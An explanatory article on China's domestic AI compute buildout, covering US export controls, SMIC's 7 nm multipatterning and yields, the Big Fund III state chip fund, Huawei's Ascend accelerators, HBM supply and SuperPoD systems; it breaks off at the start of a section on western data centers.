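# China's domestic AI chips and data centers: Huawei Ascend, SMIC and the national compute buildout

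## Export controls, SMIC's 7-nanometer process and the state chip fund

China is building its own supply of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). This includes chip factories, memory plants, processors designed by the telecoms company Huawei, and new data centers, many of them in the energy-rich west of the country. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, before the AI boom. The effort became urgent in October 2022, when the United States began to cut Chinese companies off from the fastest AI processors and the machines that make them. President Xi Jinping has since called removing such choke points a top priority, according to Bloomberg's *China’s $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs* (2025).

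### The controls, and what Nvidia can still sell

The controls that matter most here came in stages:

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts to require licenses for selling China the fastest AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The same rules cover tools for making advanced logic chips.
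- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands add their own controls on chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them.
- December 2024: BIS announces controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, with full compliance due on December 31.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider licenses case by case for chips below set speed limits, which in principle readmits some older Nvidia models.

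Allied governments often matched American controls on chipmaking tools six months late or never, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies used the delays to order years' worth of equipment.

The January 2026 export limits score a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The ceiling is 21,000, and memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026), an AI-written article on the news site Forkast. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800, but its newer B300 exceeds the ceiling at about 54,000.

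In spring 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Nvidia had licenses and orders for the H200 but had not shipped any to China. Washington wanted the chips used only in China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. According to Park, in May the United States had approved sales to ten large Chinese firms, but China had not yet cleared them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese accelerator market at zero, and Nvidia told investors to expect no data-center computing revenue from China. Those statements concern lawful sales, and Chinese AI labs still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

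### The parts of an AI chip and the units for counting them

A product sold as one AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. A factory prints circuits on a round wafer 300 mm across and cuts it into rectangles called dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them hold the data and supply it. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which links them through thousands of very short connections. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so designers put several in one package to get more computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

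Chips differ so much in speed that their number is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers (FP8). Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion in FP8, so it counts as roughly half an H100e.

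Data center operators more often state capacity in PFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) or EFLOPS (10^18) than in H100 equivalents (H100e). These figures can't be interpreted without the number format, because one EFLOPS is about 1,010 H100e in FP16 but about 505 in FP8. Both kinds of unit measure theoretical speed and leave out memory, networking and software, which determine how much of that speed a user gets.

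### How SMIC reaches 7 nm without EUV

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms). Its most advanced processes are in the 7 nm class, which is the name of a manufacturing generation and not the size of any part of the chip.

Without EUV, SMIC has to print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A lithography machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the narrowest line it can print is roughly k × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.28. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 40 nm wide, repeating every 80 nm. The tightest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm.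 EUV light, at 13.5 nm, can print that in one exposure. DUV needs multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. A common version goes like this:

1. The machine prints a row of temporary ridges 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
4. A second etch removes the ridges. Two walls now stand where each ridge was, so the spacing has dropped to 40 nm.
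5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer underneath, and further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Repeating the process halves the spacing again. Another method splits a dense pattern between two masks and prints one set of lines in the spaces left by the other. With this method, an alignment error of a few nanometers can ruin the result.

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, had already used only deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography for its first 7 nm process in 2018, before SMIC did the same. Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machines, which ASML could still sell to China, including some SMIC plants, were fully able to make 7 nm-class logic. They thought the machines could probably make more advanced chips for a buyer willing to ignore or subsidize the cost.

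Each extra round of patterning requires more deposition and etching, often requires another mask, and creates another chance to add a defect. Extra exposures also tie up the lithography machine, so it finishes fewer wafers a day. JP Morgan analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished, packaged chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. SMIC's less mature production line and restricted access to tools probably explain more of the difference than multipatterning does, since TSMC's comparable processes also rely on multipatterning.

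### From the first 7 nm chips to N+3

SMIC's 7 nm work first drew wide notice in 2022, when the teardown firm TechInsights found it in a small bitcoin-mining chip. Most people were surprised in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on its N+2 process. SMIC uses the successor process, N+3, for the Ascend 950.

The classification of N+3 is partly a matter of judgment. Tom's Hardware puts it in the 7 nm class. Epoch AI calls it a 7 nm process in one place and a 5–7 nm-class process in another, and some coverage calls it 5 nm. Transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI gives N+3 about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, which falls between the figures usually quoted for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm generations. But density also depends on how transistors are counted, and Huawei's own roadmap lists 155 million per square millimeter for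 its 2025 phone chip.

TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, twice as many as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20 percent, while TSMC plans to bring a 1.6 nm-class process into production by 2028. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made EUV machines will probably not arrive before the next decade.

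### Yield, and why large dies are expensive

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it supposes that defects fall at random and that one defect kills a die:

Y = exp(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. SMIC does not publish its yields. In an example, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The remaining figures are calculated from the formula using that defect density. The last column below multiplies the yield by the number of dies that would fit on a wafer if none were lost at the round edge.

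| Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | about 360 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | about 62 |
| 665 mm² | 18% | about 19 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | about 11 |

SMIC therefore uses more than thirty times as much wafer to produce a working die that is six times larger. This largely explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 accelerator to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. It also helps explain why phone chips were better business for SMIC and why, as Patel and colleagues reported in 2025, the company gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies.

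The results depend heavily on the assumed yield of the phone dies. The formula gives an 800 mm² die a yield of 39 percent if 85 percent of the phone dies work, and under 2 percent if only half do. It also somewhat underestimates how many large dies are usable, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's capacity conflict. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware reported a goal of raising 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. A fivefold rise to 100,000 implies a starting point near 20,000, less than half the SemiAnalysis estimate for 2025. The same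 article puts total capacity at 22 nm and below at 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, which would leave little room for the older processes in that range if the SemiAnalysis estimate is right. Huawei is also adding two plants whose ownership is unclear. Any single number for 2026 is a guess that could be off by a factor of two or three.

TSMC's capacity at processes below 7 nm is more than 11 times the combined 7 nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

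Yet SMIC can already make a lot of AI dies if it chooses to. Goujon and colleagues calculate that a quarter of China's 7 nm capacity would be enough to make about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027, even at the worst yields they consider. Half the capacity at a 50 percent yield would be enough for more than 6 million. (By the formula above, a 400 mm² die reaches a 50 percent yield only if the phone-size die reaches about 79 percent.) Nvidia shipped 6 million of its much faster Blackwell chips in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025. Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which for now limits production more than the supply of logic dies does.

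SMIC is vulnerable because its advanced lines run on foreign machines that need foreign spare parts and service. Goujon and colleagues estimate that foreign suppliers still hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools. As of August 2026, the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop maintaining controlled equipment in Chinese plants. If the bill passed and governments enforced it, tools that SMIC already owns could degrade and eventually fail. Sales at the top five Chinese toolmakers have risen at an annualized 36 percent since mid-2024, while the leading foreign firms' sales in China have slipped. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes nearly every type of chipmaking tool except lithography machines.

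### Big Fund III

Beijing's main instrument for closing such gaps is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Unlike an ordinary subsidy program, it buys shares in chip companies. Its third phase, Big Fund III, was registered on May 24, 2024 with a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) (TechNode, 2024). Big Fund III has a 15-year term, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

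The investor figures below come from SMIC's *关于订立中芯南方新合资合同及新增资扩股协议暨关联交易的公告* (2025), a stock-exchange filing about one of its subsidiaries. The capital figures for the first two phases are the amounts raised, from Huanqiu's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*.

| Phase | Founded | Capital, billion yuan | Investors | Finance ministry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 | 16 | 36.5% |
| II | 2019 | 204.2 | 28 | 11.0% |
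| III | 2024 | 344 (registered) | 19 | 17.4% |

State banks are the most notable new investors in phase III. Four of the largest hold 6.25 percent each and Bank of Communications holds 5.8 percent, so the five together own more than the finance ministry does. The policy lender China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent through its investment arm, and the city-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group holds 8.7 percent.

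The first two phases of the state chip fund spread money over the whole industry, focusing on factories. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg in June 2025 that Phase III would concentrate on bottlenecks, especially lithography and chip-design software, and hold its stakes for longer. Phase III works partly through three sub-funds. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) names two of them, Huaxin Dingxin for advanced packaging and chip designs, and Guotou Jixin for equipment and materials, and describes a third line of investment in AI chips.

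Phase III's registered capital of 344 billion yuan is the amount its shareholders have committed to pay in over a period of years. China Construction Bank, for example, has ten years to pay its 21.5 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). A fund can also raise more than its registered capital. *注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了,目标对准“卡脖子”环节*, by the Global Times reporter 倪, gives phase I's registered capital as 98.7 billion yuan, while that phase raised 138.7 billion. Phase III began operating on December 31, 2024, with a plan to invest a first 93 billion yuan in toolmakers and materials suppliers, according to Shilov's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. Six months later, according to Bloomberg, the fund had secured only a portion of the 344 billion yuan and was still preparing its first major investments.

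The largest deal with a public price came in December 2025, when Big Fund III agreed to invest $1.832 billion in SMIC South for an 8.361 percent stake, according to SMIC's filing. Of that sum, 40 percent was due by the end of 2025 and the rest by the end of 2026. SMIC South runs SMIC's production at 14 nm and below, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026), so the money supports the lines that make AI chips. SMIC's stated reason for the deal was to lower the subsidiary's debt ratio. The whole capital increase came to $7.778 billion, nearly half of it from SMIC and most of the remainder from Shanghai's public funds and companies.

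The other deals that TrendForce lists are small:

- 450 million yuan for Tuojing Jianke, which develops machines for bonding and stacking chips
- 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, a designer of image-processing circuits for cars
- 18 percent of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, a packaging company, at no stated price
- stakes of unstated value in YunSilicon, TsingMicro and a third company working on AI chips or the links between them

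None of them is a lithography company. The deals with known prices total about $1.9 billion, or 4 percent of the registered capital. Actual spending must be higher, but the amount is unknown. Patel and colleagues also say phase III invested $2 billion in the memory maker CXMT. This is doubtful, because TrendForce assigns the fund's stake in CXMT to phase II, and phase III had not yet made a large investment by mid-2025.

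In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder through a share swap, not phase III spending. SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to buy out the minority owners of a Beijing subsidiary that makes older types of chip, and the Big Fund was one of those owners (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The phase I fund holds the shares and, together with an affiliate, now owns 6.80 percent of SMIC (SMIC, 2026).

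The state chip fund's first two phases have a mixed reputation. Fortune (2024) cited notable failures and corruption scandals. Bloomberg reported that years of massive investment had produced no real breakthrough except the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone, and that Beijing, frustrated by the lack of results, had opened corruption investigations into leading chip officials in 2022.

Huanqiu defends the fund on the grounds that phase I drew in more than 500 billion yuan of other money and phase II nearly 600 billion. Some of that came from local government funds, so it is weak evidence of private confidence. The companies' records are stronger evidence in the fund's favor. Goujon and colleagues report that YMTC, a flash memory maker in which the first two phases hold more than a fifth of the shares, had 13 percent of the world market in early 2026. CXMT's share of global capacity for DRAM,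 the main working memory of computers, has risen from 10 percent to over 16 percent since 2024. Naura, another phase I investment, has overtaken Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in China. A worldwide memory shortage helped the two memory makers, and nobody can say how they would have done without the fund. Still, Bloomberg's 2025 verdict now looks too severe on the technology, though gains in market share do not rebut the separate charge of corruption.

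## Huawei's Ascend chips: design, memory supply and use

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI accelerators. The designs that matter for China's computing supply today are the 910B, the 910C and the 950. The 950 reached customers in 2026. Huawei sells it in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same logic dies but different memory.

### From the 910B to the 950

Most of the Ascend figures below come from Epoch AI and from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech by Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. The 910C's speed is the rated speed of a 384-chip system divided by 384. The 910C contains two of the same die, while the 910B contains one, so the 910B's speed and bandwidth are half the 910C's.

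| Chip | Logic dies | Rated speed, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | one of about 665 mm² | about 0.4 (FP16) | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | two of about 665 mm² | about 0.8 (FP16) | 128 GB | about 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | two of about 400 mm² | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | two of about 400 mm² | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 144 or 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
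| Nvidia H100 | one | 1 (FP16), 2 (FP8) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | two | 13.5 (FP4) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 rates lower than the 910C on the usual measure, at about 0.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) compared with about 0.8. But it is somewhat faster at 8-bit work, because the 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers and runs such work at its 16-bit speed. The 950 is more than twice as fast as the 910C where a model can use 4-bit numbers, and its links to other chips carry 2.5 times as much data.

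The 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than the 910C. Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because TSMC made most of them, whereas the 950 depends on SMIC, which has lower yields. At the defect rate assumed in the yield table above, one SMIC wafer provides enough working dies for about nine units of the 910C or 31 of the 950.

The 950DT has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, a chip four years older, but more memory and slightly more memory bandwidth. The H100 cannot calculate in FP4, so a 950DT running a 4-bit model roughly matches an H100 running an 8-bit one. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in FP4 and has twice the memory bandwidth.

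The 950DT's lower price narrows its gap with Nvidia's B300, though less than it did. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was right before the increase, then per dollar the B300 now offers 60 percent more bandwidth and over five times as much FP4 speed. Few Chinese buyers can choose the B300, however, because Nvidia cannot legally sell it to them.

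### One die, two kinds of memory

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill it processes the prompt, and in decode it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Prefill handles many tokens together, so the chip can fetch each of the model's weights once and use it thousands of times. In decode, the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token.

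For example, a model with 30 billion 8-bit weights occupies 30 GB and performs two operations per weight for each token. A 10,000-token prompt needs 600 trillion operations, which take a 950 about 0.6 seconds at its rated speed. A 950PR needs only 0.02 seconds to fetch the weights, so its slow memory hardly matters at this stage. When the model generates its answer, the arithmetic for each token takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, but the chip must fetch the 30 GB again. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a 950PR to about 53 tokens a second and a 950DT to about 133. Operators can use each fetch of the weights to serve many users at once, but the chip must also fetch separate stored data for each user's conversation.

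Huawei puts cheaper memory in the 950PR, which is meant for prefill and recommendation systems, and its best memory in the 950DT, which is meant for decode and training. Xu described both kinds as HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because the memory in a purported photograph of the chip sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, with the same capacity. Its memory is more likely related to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. CXMT already makes LPDDR in quantity, and *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that it announced two new LPDDR5X chips in September.

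The split uses scarce HBM well, but it makes the 950PR a poor substitute for the 950DT when an operator needs more decoding or training capacity.

### Where the dies and the memory came from

Huawei designs the Ascend line, but foreign companies made most of the important parts through 2025. US sanctions bar Huawei from using TSMC. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

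The wafers yielded more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. They thought SMIC would by then be able to make more Ascend dies than Huawei could find memory for.

Chinese companies also stockpiled memory, buying about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

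More HBM arrived afterwards, and Patel, Nishball and Xie describe a route that began with CoAsia, Samsung's distributor in Greater China. CoAsia supplied HBM to the chip-design company Faraday, which had it mounted beside a cheap logic die. Export rules restricted loose HBM stacks but allowed packaged chips below certain speeds, so Faraday could ship the package to China, where buyers could unsolder the memory. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed but other smuggling might continue.

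CXMT is the leading candidate to replace foreign HBM with a domestic supply. HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to run vertical connections through each die, thin the dies and stack eight or twelve of them without defects. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

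Ordinary memory competes for the same wafers and has become very profitable. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. CXMT attributed the increase to higher output and prices.

Other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for HBM and often for SMIC capacity. They include Cambricon, whose chips are popular with TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Biren, MetaX, Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Huawei's own chip plants could ease competition for logic wafers by freeing capacity at SMIC for Cambricon and others.

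### How many Ascend chips in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It builds the number from the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | what remains of the foreign stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
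| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16 percent of the chips would have Chinese-made HBM. The 910Cs would make up 29 percent of the units but provide nearly 40 percent of the computing power. Total output would be about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Some of the four numbers are less certain than others. The 950PR figure is a shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported. The 910C figure depends on how much of the stockpile reached Huawei. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent, and each ten-point change in that share would shift the figure by about 130,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips.

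The 240,000 950DTs would have 96 GB each. If Huawei built the 144 GB version instead, the same memory would supply only 160,000. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amount from jumps in the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, and calls the result highly speculative.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's total is higher, but half of it consists of 950PRs, which need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's figure is 750,000 chips, most of which still rely on foreign memory.

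The two figures for CXMT are also close, but partly by coincidence. Patel and colleagues thought it could supply memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's figure is 240,000. The earlier forecast assumed about 2 million stacks, with eight in each 910C. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips are 950DTs, which have only four larger stacks each, or about a million in total.

The newest evidence casts doubt on even that supply. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, late November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Either a Chinese supplier is producing more than it admits, or Huawei is using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes, or the figure of 240,000 chips is too high. Without those chips, the total would be about 1.26 million.

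Huawei said it had installed more than 300 systems of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips by September 2025, and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full size, the additional 700 systems would contain about 270,000 chips. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for the 910C, since Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers, but it does not confirm them.

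Demand exceeds supply, as Huawei itself admitted in September, according to Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The AI lab DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

### SuperPoDs: many weak chips in one system

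Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and chips sit idle while they wait for data. To reduce this waiting, Nvidia usually connects 72 powerful chips in one rack, the NVL72, with very fast links. Huawei connects far more chips across many racks and calls the result a SuperPoD.

The first, sold as a cloud service under the name CloudMatrix 384, has 384 Ascend 910C chips in twelve racks and network switches in another four. It uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, because copper cables cannot carry such fast signals far enough. Any chip can send data to any other at about 0.4 TB/s, even when all are sending at once.

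Huawei's design for the larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups through a further layer of switches, for a total of 8,192 chips. Huawei planned this full version for the fourth quarter of 2026. In September, Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gave the existing system's maximum as 1,024 chips.

The case for this approach is that enough weak chips can outperform a few strong ones. Patel, Nishball and Xie calculate that CloudMatrix 384 has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Large systems also suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which have many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. An operator can spread the sub-networks over hundreds of chips, so each chip has less to store and read. The messages between chips are then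 small, and the delay in sending each one matters more than the link's bandwidth.

Huawei also argues that SuperPoDs use more of each chip's computing power. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports a keynote by Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, on clusters of 100,000 chips. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time with ordinary eight-chip servers. In a Huawei simulation, 4,096-chip SuperPoDs raised the share of rated speed that a 100,000-chip cluster achieves by a factor of 2.75. Another account of the event, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), reports a rise from 20 to 35 percent, a factor of 1.75. The comparisons may have different starting points, and neither account gives measurements from a working cluster of that size.

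CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, or about 2.5 times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Xie think this drawback is acceptable for China because it has plenty of power and is short of chips.

The more serious objection is that Huawei's bandwidth figure isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip for the Atlas 950. Epoch AI takes that to be the sum of both directions, which would mean each chip can send about 1 TB/s, slightly more than the 0.9 TB/s of a Blackwell chip in an NVL72. But a Blackwell chip can send data at that rate to any other chip in the rack, while Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links, any of which may be congested.

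Nvidia's systems also have a weakness outside the rack, where bandwidth drops ninefold, to about 0.1 TB/s per chip. A fair comparison would therefore need two figures that Huawei has not published: the bandwidth between distant chips in a SuperPoD and the total bandwidth between the system's two halves.

Building larger systems also doesn't ease the chip shortage. Huawei says the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 system, with 56.8 times as many processors. The 144 in Nvidia's name refers to dies, and the ratio is about 114 to one when counting packaged chips. All 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 full-size systems.

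### CANN and the record on real models

CANN is Huawei's software layer for programming Ascend chips, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Such software can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one serving program as with another.

CANN dates from 2018 and remains much less mature than CUDA. Older Ascend chips also required a different programming style from Nvidia's, but the 950 adds hardware for the style that CUDA uses. Huawei has opened much of CANN's source code, and Wang said that outsiders now make up 61 percent of CANN's developers and that more than 5,200 people are active each month.

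Running finished models is the better-established use of Ascend chips. Huawei ran DeepSeek's R1 on 910Bs and 910Cs in early 2025, but in September 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's tokens. DeepSeek has since adapted its models to Ascend and wants the 160,000 950DTs to run them.

Training on Ascend has gone less smoothly. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on the chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

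Some developers have since trained models successfully on Ascend. The Beijing lab Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend. This shows that CANN can support a complete training run, but GLM-Image is far smaller than a leading language model. The delivery company Meituan has reportedly trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, which would be a much more demanding test. However, "domestic" can also mean chips from Huawei's rivals, so the report is better evidence about Chinese hardware in general than about CANN. Wang said more than 40 models had been trained from scratch on Ascend, but that number is hard to interpret without the models' sizes.

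Leading Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia for training in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. However, DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its V5 model in 2027, as Li reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

### The roadmap and LogicFolding

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned. The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029, and Huawei says each generation will be twice as fast as the last.

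The 960DT should reach 2 PFLOPS in FP8, about the same as an H100. It will have 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is as much memory as two 144 GB 950DTs or three of the 96 GB version. The new chip needs just as much memory for each unit of speed, so an earlier launch will not by itself give China more computing power while HBM is the bottleneck.

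Huawei has also scaled down the system around the chip. In 2025 it planned an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips, but the version it announced a year later has 4,096. This version converts electrical signals to light a few centimeters from the chips. Huawei says this replaces 48,000 ordinary optical modules with 5,500 new ones and saves more than 550 kilowatts.

The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 will probably use the slightly denser N+4. Most of the promised speed increase must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make manufacturing harder.

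Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. Tiny copper pads join the dies directly, so some signals can travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die. This fits more transistors into the same area without printing smaller features. China can still import most of the bonding tools, and the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar technique.

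Huawei is using LogicFolding in phones first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin phone chip, the first with the technology, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter, uses 41 percent less power and runs 13 percent faster. The chip cannot deliver the power saving and the speed gain together, because Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed. Huawei had begun testing the 2027 version by October, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

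The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Stacking dies is harder in an AI accelerator than in a phone chip, because an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts rather than perhaps 10, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Larger dies also reduce yield. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. With 800 mm² dies at the same defect rate, little more than 1 percent of stacks will work. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still have to make enough good ones. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028, two years before the 990, and on a much denser process.

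## Data centers: East Data, West Computing and Huawei's Horinger campus

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, and three other departments approved a plan for eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers. The project, called "East Data, West Computing", moves computing work from the crowded east to regions with more land and power. At its launch the Chinese government compared it to earlier projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country.

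### Why move west, and what can move

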